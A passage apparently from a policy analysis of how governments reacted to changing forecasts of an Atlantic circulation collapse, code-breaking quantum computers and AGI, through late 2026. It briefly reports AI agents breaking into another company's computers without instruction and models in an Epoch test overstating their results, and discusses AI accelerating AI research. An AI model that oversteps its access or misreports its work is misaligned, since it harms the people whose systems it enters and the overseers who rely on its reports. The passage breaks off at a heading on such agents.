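A better explanation is that governments had already promised to cut emissions. A minister who accepts the worst forecast can reply that the country has a target, and that the AMOC is one more reason to meet it. Governments that miss such targets usually do so because of cost or political opposition, and a new forecast removes neither. Adapting would also be difficult, because a collapse could bring severe cold to countries preparing for heat. The climate scientist Bill Hare said at the summit in Turkey that he did not know "how we would prepare for an AMOC collapse".

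No single government controls the outcome, either. Gunnarsson (2026), in *Iceland and the AMOC*, writes that a nation of 400,000 has very little influence over global emissions, and compares it to the small island states that won the 1.5°C target in Paris in 2015 and remain in danger a decade later. Iceland could eliminate its emissions and barely change the odds of an AMOC collapse, so it makes sense for Iceland to focus on preparedness and diplomacy. The large emitters could change the odds by acting together, as governments did to protect the ozone layer, but each would pay for its own cuts while everyone shared the benefit. A small country could lead research into reflecting sunlight to cool the planet, and Gunnarsson wants Iceland to consider doing so, though he still regards faster emissions cuts as essential.

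### The case for monitoring first

When estimates for the AMOC range from a collapse in the 2030s to none this century, governments have a good argument for measuring before they do anything drastic. In 2009–10 the RAPID monitoring array recorded a drop of about 30% in the AMOC's flow, which looked like the start of a collapse. Further measurements and analysis traced at least part of the drop to unusual winds, and the flow recovered. A government with an automatic trigger might have responded to a false alarm. More data can also make warnings more useful. *Abrupt Gulf Stream path changes are a precursor to a collapse* (van Westen and Dijkstra, 2026) describes a detailed ocean simulation in which the Gulf Stream jumped 219 km north within two years, a few decades before the AMOC collapsed. Satellites could detect such a jump.

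Monitoring is also cheap compared with rebuilding an energy system, and it would be useful even if reliable warnings prove impossible. ARIA's *From signals to decisions* (2026) makes this argument for the agency's own programme. After talking to potential users, the agency concluded that "an early warning system cannot end with a warning". It now asks researchers to identify which decisions a forecast could change and how long officials have to make them. It plans to test a first product on a real decision in late 2027.

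These are good reasons to monitor, but much weaker reasons to put off cutting emissions. Scientists expect to need RAPID data until at least 2033 to separate human influence from natural variation, and the measurements currently take about two years to become available. If governments wait for that answer, then take three years to pass laws and 25 to eliminate emissions, they would finish in 2063 at the earliest. That is the same year a collapse could begin under medium emissions, according to the 2025 study. The calculation is crude, since partial cuts would help along the way and the study's date is itself uncertain. But it leaves no room for further delay, and it assumes that RAPID stays funded until 2033.

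## How have deadlines changed as code-breaking quantum computers came to look closer?

Researchers can estimate how large a quantum computer must be to break today's public-key encryption, whereas nobody knows how much more warming the Atlantic circulation can withstand. The best-known estimate of the required size fell twentyfold in 2025. Governments already had plans to replace that encryption, so they could respond by moving the deadlines.

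Public-key encryption lets two computers that have never communicated agree on a secret key. RSA, the best-known system, works because computers can easily multiply two large prime numbers but cannot recover the primes from the product in any reasonable time. In an RSA-2048 key, the product is 617 digits long. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor published an algorithm that would let a quantum computer find the primes. A version of it also breaks elliptic-curve encryption, which does the same job as RSA with shorter keys. Nobody has built a quantum computer large enough to run these attacks, but adversaries can already store encrypted messages to read once one exists.

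### A smaller machine, on paper

Quantum computers calculate with qubits, which make frequent errors. Engineers have to combine many physical qubits into one reliable "logical" qubit, so most of the machine corrects errors.

*How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) estimated that breaking an RSA-2048 key would take 20 million physical qubits and eight hours. It assumed a flat grid of superconducting qubits, each connected only to its neighbours and making about one error per thousand operations. In May 2025, Craig Gidney of Google kept those assumptions and lowered the estimate to under a million qubits in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits*.

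The 2019 design needed about 6,190 logical qubits, and the 2025 design needs 1,399. Dividing each design's total physical qubits by these figures gives about 3,200 physical qubits per logical qubit in 2019 and about 700 in 2025. The drop in the total therefore came about equally from using fewer logical qubits and from needing fewer physical qubits to correct errors in each one.

Gidney shrank the calculation by using approximate arithmetic. The new method splits one huge multiplication into many small ones, works through them in turn and keeps only the leading digits, so the machine never stores the full result. The approximation causes about 1% of runs to fail, but an attacker can repeat them. Gidney also packed idle qubits more densely and set aside less space for preparing the special states that some operations use up. But the new design performs about two and a half times as many basic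 operations and takes days instead of hours.

Researchers published lower figures in 2026, but most of them assume a different kind of machine.

| Estimate for RSA-2048 | Assumed hardware | Physical qubits | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Superconducting grid | 20 million | 8 hours |
| May 2025 | Same grid | Under 1 million | Under a week |
| Early 2026 ("Pinnacle") | Superconducting, with many more connections | Under 100,000 | Nearly a month |
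| March 2026 | Individual atoms | About 102,000 | 97 days |
| October 2026 | "Cat" qubits | About 23,000 | 3.14 days |
| November 2026 | Same grid as 2019 | 1 million | 2.66 days |

Progress on the original hardware has been modest since 2025. *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* (2026) reduced the time for a million-qubit machine from 3.10 days to 2.66 days. The smallest machine in the table comes from *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026), which assumes that one of the two main kinds of error never occurs. The Pinnacle design connects each qubit to ten others. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that a simpler machine with half a million qubits would probably be easier to build.

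The October estimate is almost 900 times lower than the first, but the two describe different machines, so they are not directly comparable. The new designs still matter because each gives engineers another way to build a code-breaking quantum computer.

Quantum computers may break elliptic-curve cryptography first. *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026) cites researchers' 2026 estimate that fewer than half a million superconducting qubits could break a common type in minutes.

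To turn an estimate of the qubits needed for code-breaking into a date, officials also need a forecast of hardware progress, which is much harder to calculate. Existing machines are far smaller than required. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) cites error-corrected processing on up to 500 atoms and traps that hold more than 6,000. A twentyfold cut in the number of qubits required brings the date forward by 4.3 years if the largest usable machine doubles in size every year, or by 8.6 years if doubling takes two years.

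### From 2035 to 2030

In May 2022, a White House memorandum set 2035 as the target for removing as much of the quantum risk as feasible. That September, the National Security Agency (NSA) chose the same year for systems that carry classified or other sensitive national security information, according to Nextgov's *NSA Releases Post-Quantum Algorithms, Aims for Full Implementation by 2035* (2022). This target was already ambitious because, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. National Security Agency Issues Update on Quantum-Resistant Encryption*, the agency has said that new cryptography "can take 20 years or more" to reach all of those systems.

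Other bodies then added intermediate dates. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets American civilian standards, proposed in a 2024 draft to "deprecate" RSA-2048 after 2030, meaning that organisations could still use it but would have to accept the risk.

| Set in | Body | Intermediate dates | Final date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | White House and NSA | New national security purchases must comply from January 2027 | 2035 |
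| November 2024 | NIST (draft) | RSA-2048 deprecated after 2030 | 2035 |
| March 2025 | UK | Plans by 2028, highest-priority systems by 2031 | 2035 |
| June 2025 | EU | High-risk systems by the end of 2030 | 2035, where feasible |
| June 2026 | White House | Most important civilian systems by the end of 2030 (keys) and 2031 (signatures) | None given |
| October 2026 | NIST (final) | RSA and elliptic curves of every approved size deprecated after 2030 | 2035 |

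The biggest official change was the White House's executive order of 22 June 2026, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026). It requires civilian agencies to protect the exchange of encryption keys by the end of 2030 and digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or wrote a program, by the end of 2031. Key exchange is more urgent because an adversary can record messages now and decrypt them later, whereas forging a signature requires a working quantum computer. Kelley (2026) reported in *OMB issues instructions for agency migration to quantum-proof encryption* that the budget office issued its instructions within three days, although the order had allowed 90.

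The executive order moves the deadline from 2035 to 2030 only for systems that the government has classed as high-value or high-impact, although Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, describes it as moving the whole federal deadline. It includes no money and depends on what Congress provides. Stimers (2026), in *President Trump Signs 2 Quantum Executive Orders*, reports that a second order signed at the same time calls for developing a large quantum computer, so the government is also trying to speed up the technology that the deadline is meant to guard against.

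Companies have set new deadlines too. Muncaster (2026) reported in *Microsoft Accelerates Quantum-Safe Push with New Timeline* that Google had set a target of 2029 and that Microsoft had brought its timetable forward in July.

### Did the deadlines follow the estimates?

Deadlines have followed changes in the forecasts only loosely. The order came 13 months after Gidney's paper, which is quick for a large government. It made the deadline for the most important systems four to five years earlier, about what a twentyfold cut in the estimated number of qubits needed would justify if machines doubled in size every year. But the order cites no qubit estimate. Its stated reasons are that adversaries may build large quantum computers and may already be storing American data, and both were equally good reasons in 2022.

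NIST's draft already included the 2030 date six months before Gidney published. The White House seems to have taken this existing intermediate date and made it compulsory for some systems. NIST's final report keeps 2035 as the year for disallowing the old methods, according to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026). It changes the scope of the 2030 step, which now covers RSA and elliptic curves at all approved key sizes, as Ivezic (2026) notes in *NIST IR 8547 Final*.

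The final deadline has stayed at 2035 even though the estimate has fallen twentyfold. This looks like an underreaction, but the target may have been early enough to allow for some bad news, and if replacement normally takes 20 years, setting an earlier date might not make anyone finish sooner. Neither possibility protects organisations with long-lived secrets. By Mosca's inequality, an agency that finishes at the end of 2030 will still have exposed some of its ten-year secrets if the computer arrives before the end of 2040.

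### The warning of December 2026

AI research prompted the sharpest acceleration, which had little to do with quantum computers. On 2 December 2026 the NSA told operators of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" the change, because AI companies had disclosed discoveries that weaken some of the cryptography now in use. Three days later, in a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI said their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. Both companies moved the replacement of their own encryption from "several years out" to the first half of 2027. Google, Microsoft and Cloudflare also moved their deadlines forward, according to *Tech giants accelerate post-quantum cryptography rollouts* (Irei, 2026).

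Neither the agencies nor the two companies have named the affected systems. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda, who infers that the attack runs on ordinary computers and that the most common elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. He thinks RSA might still serve as a stopgap.

The official messages confused many people. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the American agencies said the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Yet the NSA wanted immediate action. The two positions are compatible because replacing the encryption takes a long time.

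The new standards rely on different mathematics, and Anthropic and OpenAI say the weaknesses do not affect them. A plan made for quantum computers therefore also worked against these weaknesses, partly by luck. It is impossible to calculate how fast governments reacted because the companies are keeping the dates of the discoveries secret.

### Why there was a plan to speed up

NIST began its search for replacement algorithms in 2016 and published the first three standards in August 2024, nine months before Gidney's paper, so officials who believed his new estimate already knew how to respond. By contrast, British ministers had no plan for a lockdown in March 2020, and Iceland's ministries are still working out what a collapse of the Atlantic circulation would require.

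Having one recognised standards body also helped, because a bank and its suppliers can only change encryption together, and NIST gave them the same algorithms to adopt. Gayton (2026), in *Post-quantum regulations converge on 2030*, finds that Australia, the EU and the United States set different priorities but settled on roughly the same year. The policy also has few natural opponents, since it doesn't put anyone out of business and many companies make money from it.

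The third advantage was that outsiders could check the estimates. When an estimate falls, other researchers can see which assumption changed and redo the calculation. But no government has tied its deadlines to these estimates, so officials still decide case by case what a new one means for the deadlines.

That openness may be ending. The paper giving the 2026 elliptic-curve estimate withholds its circuits and includes only a cryptographic proof that they have the stated properties, although others had published a comparable design by June. Anthropic and OpenAI are not publishing their methods at all. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) complains that NIST's only statement on the December discoveries named no algorithms, and that the experts who know more cannot speak. Secrecy keeps attacks from criminals, but most organisations then have to trust others' word that the threat is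 urgent.

### Doubts about the threat and the cost of hurrying

Some scientists doubt that a code-breaking quantum computer will ever exist. The mathematician Gil Kalai has long argued that noise will keep quantum computers too small to be useful. Recent experiments count against his argument, since researchers have operated atomic systems below the error threshold, where adding qubits makes a calculation more reliable. But these experiments do not prove that engineers can go from hundreds of qubits to hundreds of thousands.

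A more practical objection is that most organisations face bigger dangers. Human error causes most data breaches, according to IBM figures cited in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026), and in Shaw's banking example the quantum threat did not change the order of priorities. This is a good argument for fixing other problems first, but a weaker one for putting off the inventory of vulnerable systems, which costs little and is useful whatever happens. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that even the experts who urged calm in December told businesses to move quickly.

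Replacing encryption in a hurry is expensive. In 2024 the White House estimated that moving federal civilian systems to new encryption would cost about $7.1 billion over ten years. A shorter schedule gives agencies less chance to wait until equipment wears out before replacing it. Some devices cannot accept new software, and an organisation that switches to a stopgap this year may have to pay for a second change later.

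Researchers have also had less time to test the new algorithms than the old ones. In 2022 two researchers broke SIKE, a candidate NIST was still considering, in about an hour on an ordinary computer. On 30 November 2026, two days before the NSA's warning, Anthropic published separate research that weakens the mathematics behind two of the new standards. The method doesn't break either standard in practice, but Otto reports that the company is now "somewhat less confident" in them over the long run.

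Organisations can limit this risk by using an old and a new method together, so that an attacker has to break both. NIST's final report allows this when two computers agree on a key, though the combination offers less protection if the old method is already weak. Organisations can also design systems to make the next replacement easier, as the NSA recommends.

Britain's NCSC, the government's cybersecurity centre, responded to the American warning without changing its dates. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, told organisations with sensitive data or critical systems to speed up, but advised "a measured approach" for most others. That seems right, because the date of the threat is so uncertain and organisations differ widely in how long their data must stay secret.

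## How did governments respond as AI forecasts shortened between 2022 and 2025?

Forecasts of AGI depend much more on judgement than estimates of the size of a code-breaking quantum computer do, and several AGI forecasts shortened by more than a decade between 2022 and 2023. Governments took safety measures in 2023. In 2025 some governments withdrew or softened those measures, although many forecasters still expected AGI in the early 2030s.

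### Researchers and crowds

Each date in the table is the one to which the forecasters gave even odds.

| Forecast | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, every task | 2060 (made in 2022) | 2047 (2023) |
| AI researchers, every occupation | 2164 (2022) | 2116 (2023) |
| Metaculus, weaker AGI | 2042 (2022) | 2026 (2023) |
| Metaculus, stronger AGI | 2057 (2022) | 2031 (2023) |
| Metaculus, stronger AGI | July 2031 (early 2025) | November 2033 (early 2026) |
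| Daniel Kokotajlo, AGI | 2028 (April 2025) | December 2030 (January 2026) |
| Eli Lifland, AGI | 2031 (April 2025) | January 2035 (January 2026) |

The researchers' dates come from the survey by Grace and colleagues, who emailed about 20,000 recent authors in October 2023. They offered $50 and described the subject vaguely, so that people with strong views about AI's future would not be more likely to reply. About 15% responded. Each respondent answered a random selection of the questions and gave three pairs of a year and a probability for each milestone. The team fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps require judgement, so another analyst could get different dates from the same answers.

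The dates depend heavily on how the team framed the questions, but the change since 2022 seems real. Even in the format that produces later dates, respondents put human-level performance at every task 34 years away, compared with 37 years in the combined 2022 result.

Other answers in the survey changed much less. The date by which researchers gave machines a 10% chance of outperforming humans at every task moved from 2029 to 2027. Predictions for 32 narrower tasks moved one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. The median researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad, the same as in 2022. A security ministry already planning for the earliest plausible dates therefore learned less from the survey than the 13-year shift in the headline forecast suggests.

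Researchers had also underestimated AI progress before. In 2022 they expected AI to be able to write simple Python code around 2027, but it could arguably do so by 2023, according to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that focuses on AI.

The crowd forecasts on Metaculus fell further. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported drops of about 16 and 26 years within a year for two definitions of AGI. The weaker definition requires a single system to do tasks such as solving school maths problems from a picture. The stronger one also requires it to assemble a car from instructions and pass as human in a two-hour test. 80,000 Hours thinks the stronger definition requires too much robotics and too little ability to carry out long projects. The Metaculus forecasters also seem to be unusually interested in AI. In 2022,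 33 "superforecasters", people with excellent records of forecasting political questions, gave only a 25% chance of AGI by 2048 under the same definition.

### *AI 2027* and its revisions

Forecasts shortened again after late 2024, when OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) describes a fictional company that automates AI research in 2027. The company's AI systems then design ever better successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The scenario has two endings, one in which the developers slow down and one in which they race ahead.

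The year in the title of *AI 2027* was its authors' single most likely date, and their medians were already later at publication. Over the next nine months, Kokotajlo moved his median later by more than two years, and Lifland, a co-author, moved his by about four. Kokotajlo said in November that progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario. Lifland first moved his forecast later after corrections to the group's forecasting model. According to the AI Futures Project, he had previously shortened it five times in a row, from 2060 in 2021 to 2031, so an official extrapolating from those revisions would have expected it to shorten again.

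80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* gives reasons for the wider change of mood. Developers had hoped that training models on maths and coding, where answers are easy to check, would also make them better at messier work, but it mostly did not. More than two-thirds of the improvement in reasoning models seemed to come from running them for longer on each problem, and there were not enough computer chips to repeat that increase. The article also gives a reason to doubt this explanation, which is that AI companies have usually found something else to scale up when one method stopped producing gains.

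### The measures of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It is built on foundation models, which are large AI models that people can adapt to many uses. Early in 2023 the UK government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, according to Kraus's *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (2025). The taskforce seems to have been the first substantial funded response. The G7 group of rich democracies began talks that produced a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers, which included testing whether models could replicate themselves.

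President Joe Biden signed an executive order on 30 October 2023 that required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the US government. Two days later the UK opened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where governments including the United States and China signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI. The UK turned its AI taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, a public body that tests new models, and the United States set up its own institute that November. By late 2024 an international network linked these institutes with others in countries such as Japan and Canada.

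The EU took longer because it was writing a statute. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, with stricter rules for riskier uses of AI. A model like the one behind ChatGPT doesn't fit this scheme because it isn't built for a particular use. ChatGPT's popularity surprised EU legislators, according to *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024). But the member states were already working on rules for such models. In 2022, France had proposed covering general-purpose AI. The states' joint position that December included provisions on it only days after ChatGPT's release, so they had almost certainly begun writing them earlier.

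The European Parliament added requirements for foundation models to the draft AI Act in June 2023. That autumn, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding rules for these models with codes of conduct. GZERO Media's *EU AI regulation efforts hit a snag* interpreted this as an attempt to help European AI companies. Mistral was a promising French one, and its co-founder Cédric O, a former government minister, warned that the Act "could kill Mistral". American companies also lobbied, as Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) describes.

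Negotiators settled the dispute in December 2023, and Agence Europe judged that Parliament's approach had mostly prevailed. The AI Act sets rules for general-purpose models and further rules for the most capable ones, which could pose risks to the whole EU market. It became law in August 2024, 20 months after ChatGPT's release, and the rules for general-purpose models began to apply a year later.

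### The turn of 2025

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order. At a summit in Paris the next month, Vice President JD Vance criticised "hand-wringing about safety". The United States and the UK refused to sign the closing statement, and the summit became better known for AI investments worth more than 100 billion. The British institute then replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security" and said it would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, newly tasked with guarding against "burdensome" foreign regulation. In June the G7 leaders issued a statement on AI and prosperity that did not contain the word "safety".

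The European Commission withdrew a proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI. In November 2025, in a package called the Digital Omnibus, it proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software for choosing job applicants or assessing credit. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, one reason was that companies did not yet have the technical standards they needed to comply. The final version, which became law in July 2026, moves the main deadline from August 2026 to December 2027. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies not to mistake it for a broad pause.

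Some measures lasted better than others. Trump could cancel an executive order with a signature, but the European Commission needed eight months and the approval of two other institutions to postpone some deadlines. The British and American institutes lost part of their remit but kept testing models. The rules for general-purpose models, the part of the EU Act most relevant to AGI, took effect in August 2025 as planned.

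### What moved policy?

The researcher survey cannot have prompted the measures of 2023. It closed only six days before Biden signed his executive order, and Grace and colleagues did not publish the results until January 2024, so the policy lag measured from that survey is negative. AI Impacts, which runs the surveys, repeated it in 2024 but had not released the results by October 2025, so governments had no newer results during the turn of 2025.

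Crowd forecasts were public in 2023, and officials may have noticed them. But ChatGPT probably influenced both forecasters and governments, so the fact that forecasts and policy moved together is weak evidence that one caused the other.

The events of 2025 are a better test. The Metaculus forecast for the stronger form of AGI was October 2031 in 2023 and July 2031 at the start of 2025. Governments were adding safety measures in 2023 and removing them in 2025 under almost the same forecast, with two fewer years to prepare. By June 2025 the forecast had moved later, to 2033, according to *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025). That change came too late to explain the revoked order or the Paris summit, though it might have made the G7 leaders slightly less concerned.

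ChatGPT's visibility explains the timing in 2023 much better. The service had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January, and within four months of its release 58% of American adults had heard of it. Voters, journalists and colleagues were suddenly asking ministers about AI. But visibility only explains why governments acted. It doesn't explain why they later changed course, because ChatGPT was even better known by then. Kraus argues that ChatGPT's release also made companies and countries afraid of missing out, as they saw how much money they might make.

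Expert warnings probably influenced what governments did. In March 2023 a widely publicised open letter called for a pause in training more powerful systems, and in May another compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Without these letters, politicians might have treated ChatGPT mainly as a question of copyright and cheating in schools. The letters appear to have publicised existing worries rather than a sudden change in researchers' opinions, since the median estimate of extinction risk was the same before and after. Researchers disagreed about the remedy. In the 2023 survey, 35% thought slower progress would be best for humanity and 38% preferred faster progress.

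The 2024 election is the simplest explanation for the American reversal. The Republican platform had promised to repeal Biden's order, and many Republicans regarded "AI safety" as a cover for left-wing social policy. Trump's victory then gave other governments a reason to avoid annoying him. But France had turned against binding rules for general-purpose models a year before he was elected. By the time he won, it had also started planning the Paris summit and questioning the liability law, so its change of mind must have had other causes.

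Competition with China, and for Europe with the United States, explains more of the pattern outside Washington. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that caused record losses in the shares of the chipmaker Nvidia, and a prominent Trump donor called it "AI's Sputnik moment". Republicans had promised the repeal the previous summer, so DeepSeek cannot have caused it, but the release strengthened the case for moving fast. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) connects the EU's deregulation to geopolitical competition and notes that leading AI companies often use talk of a race to resist oversight.

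A government that expects AGI soon may also want to remove restrictions faster if it believes that the first country to build it will gain a lasting advantage. In late 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. Some officials may therefore have retreated from safety measures because they took short forecasts seriously. Others had never based their policy on AGI. In mid-2024 Ojanen and colleagues questioned 29 European specialists in AI policy, several of whom were more worried about near-term harms to society than about extinction.

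Governments therefore seem to have responded mostly to ChatGPT and the open letters in 2023, and mostly to the US election and economic rivalry in 2025. Forecasts may have helped persuade individual officials, but there is little sign that governments followed the forecasts in either year.

### Did governments correct an overreaction?

Supporters of the retreat think the earlier measures threatened a valuable technology before anyone knew what rules it needed. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan said AI was too important "to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the EU Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the delay postponed these requirements without fixing them. Another reason to wait is that a law requiring one round of safety tests before release assumes that training ends when a model goes on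 sale, which would no longer be true of systems that keep learning while people use them.

Raposo's criticism may well be right, but it is not evidence of an overreaction to the shorter forecasts, because the Commission proposed rules for high-risk systems in 2021, when Metaculus users still expected AGI in the second half of the century. The measures that followed ChatGPT were mostly cheap or voluntary. The £100 million for the British taskforce was less than a tenth of what the UK spent on its response to the 2009 flu pandemic, and G7 leaders did not oblige any company to follow their code. It is hard to see how the costs of such measures could have exceeded their expected benefits, unless officials thought the risk was close to zero. The binding rules for general-purpose models are a more plausible example of overreaction, but they did not yet apply when the retreat started.

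Waiting is useful only if governments learn something in the meantime, so it made sense to keep the testing institutes and to postpone rules that lacked technical standards. Revoking the American order is harder to defend, because its reporting requirement would have given officials information about what the most powerful models could do.

Kraus accepts that waiting has benefits but says the retreat may be "AI policy's most consequential gamble to date". He points out that AI has no equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, that nobody has a reliable way to verify an agreement between rival powers, and that negotiating one could take years. Evidence of danger was also growing. In 2025 Anthropic tightened its safeguards because it was concerned its models might help someone make biological weapons.

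There is good reason to give AGI forecasts less weight, since the crowd is self-selected and the researchers gave inconsistent answers. But that doesn't support a change of direction in 2025, when the evidence had not become more reassuring. Even the longer forecasts at the end of that year put AGI more than two decades earlier than those of early 2022. If an international agreement takes three years to negotiate and five to put into operation, governments would have had to start in 2025 to have it working by 2033, the crowd's later date.

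## What did governments do when AI forecasts shortened again in 2026?

At the start of 2026, some prominent forecasters were still moving their AGI dates later. By November they had moved them much earlier, largely because of evidence that AI was speeding up AI research. In July, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) had broken into another company's computers, although nobody had told them to. The British and American governments announced most of their measures between September and December, and this timing helps show what they were responding to.

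### Research at double speed

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks between August and October examining whether AI was accelerating research at Anthropic, and published its findings on 5 November. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further.

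According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR reached this estimate by reviewing computing power, staffing, employee surveys and performance data for released and unreleased models, and by interviewing about 15 employees. Its researchers were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. But the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the result may not apply to messier work.

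Outsiders cannot check the most important evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but ministers have to trust its interpretation of data that, by its own account, often had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, and investors may welcome news that its research is accelerating. This is only a weak reason for suspicion, because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been calling for slower development, as ABC News noted in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026).

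One earlier sign came in July, when METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculated that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's output, although others at METR disagreed. Kwa based the calculation on Anthropic's figure that its staff were adding eight times as much code a day as in 2021–24.

Anthropic's own threshold for "dramatic" acceleration requires progress to be twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause. The company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the November report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but said those models might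 already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### Forecasts of 2027 and 2050

In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved the AI Futures Project's forecast dates closer again because coding agents had improved faster than the forecasters had expected. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little further change.

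METR's report then surprised the group. Even its most aggressive forecasting model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November. Five days after the report, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave shorter forecasts and named the report as the biggest single reason for the change. On 19 November, *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reported that the forecasting group Sentinel had also shortened its forecast.

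| Forecast | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo: AI can replace a leading company's software engineers | Late 2029 (around January) | Mid-2028 (April) |
| Kokotajlo: AI can replace the best human AI researchers | End of 2028 (August) | 2027 (November) |
| Sentinel: superhuman AI | 2031 | About 2028 (November) |

The time left in Kokotajlo's forecast for automated AI researchers at least halved, from about 28 months in mid-August to under 14 in November, though the change looks small in years. Lifland and colleagues also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They published in a hurry and warned that their modelling might contain errors, though they doubted that any would change the main conclusion. Their forecast for automated researchers assumes that nobody deliberately slows development, so a government could make it wrong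 by doing so.

Other experts expect such systems much later. When the Forecasting Research Institute polled its panel in April and May, the median forecast for AGI was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, assuming it arrives this century.

Differences in definition explain little of the gap. Lifland and colleagues forecast AI that beats top experts, while the panel's AGI only has to beat a 90th-percentile professional, yet their date is about two decades earlier than the panel's. The panel's other conditions, about cost and agreement that AGI exists, seem unlikely to add twenty years. The panel answered before METR's report and might give earlier dates now.

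A test by the research group Epoch AI supports a slower forecast. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better but already knew of the method, and still did not fully solve the task.

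This result is compatible with METR's. AI can double the pace of research by writing code and running experiments while people still supply most of the good ideas. But a company cannot replace its best researchers until AI supplies those ideas too. Epoch's test is direct evidence about whether AI can do that. It gives some reason to doubt a 2027 date, but not a strong one, because it covered only a few models and one problem.

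### Which experts should a government follow?

One option is to follow whoever has been right recently. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts had also underestimated it. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Anyone who assumed that what these leaders promised in six months would take six to eighteen months would have forecast well.

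Todd's comparison is a good reason to give the superforecasters' forecast of 2047 less weight. It is weaker support for 2027, because 18 months is a short record, and people who correctly predict steady improvement can still be wrong about how much improvement it takes to replace researchers. Company leaders also use their predictions to raise money.

The forecasts that shortened in November are not independent either. The AI Futures Project relied heavily on METR's report, and Cotra used the same report to argue that a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The AI Futures Project also failed to anticipate METR's result, which shows that its earlier forecasts were too confident, and its new ones may be too.

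A government can give weight to both groups' forecasts. Suppose an official thinks there is one chance in five that the AI Futures Project is right, and otherwise trusts the panel. If the project's range means a 50% chance before 2028 and the panel's forecast implies almost none, the official should put the chance at about 10%. That is too low to justify reorganising an economy, but high enough to justify cheap measures that take effect within months. The official would reach much the same conclusion if they gave the project only one chance in ten of being right.

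Governments can also rely less on forecasters by examining the evidence themselves. METR has already seen the redacted data, so a government with the power to demand that data would not need to wait for new research.

### Agents that exceeded their instructions

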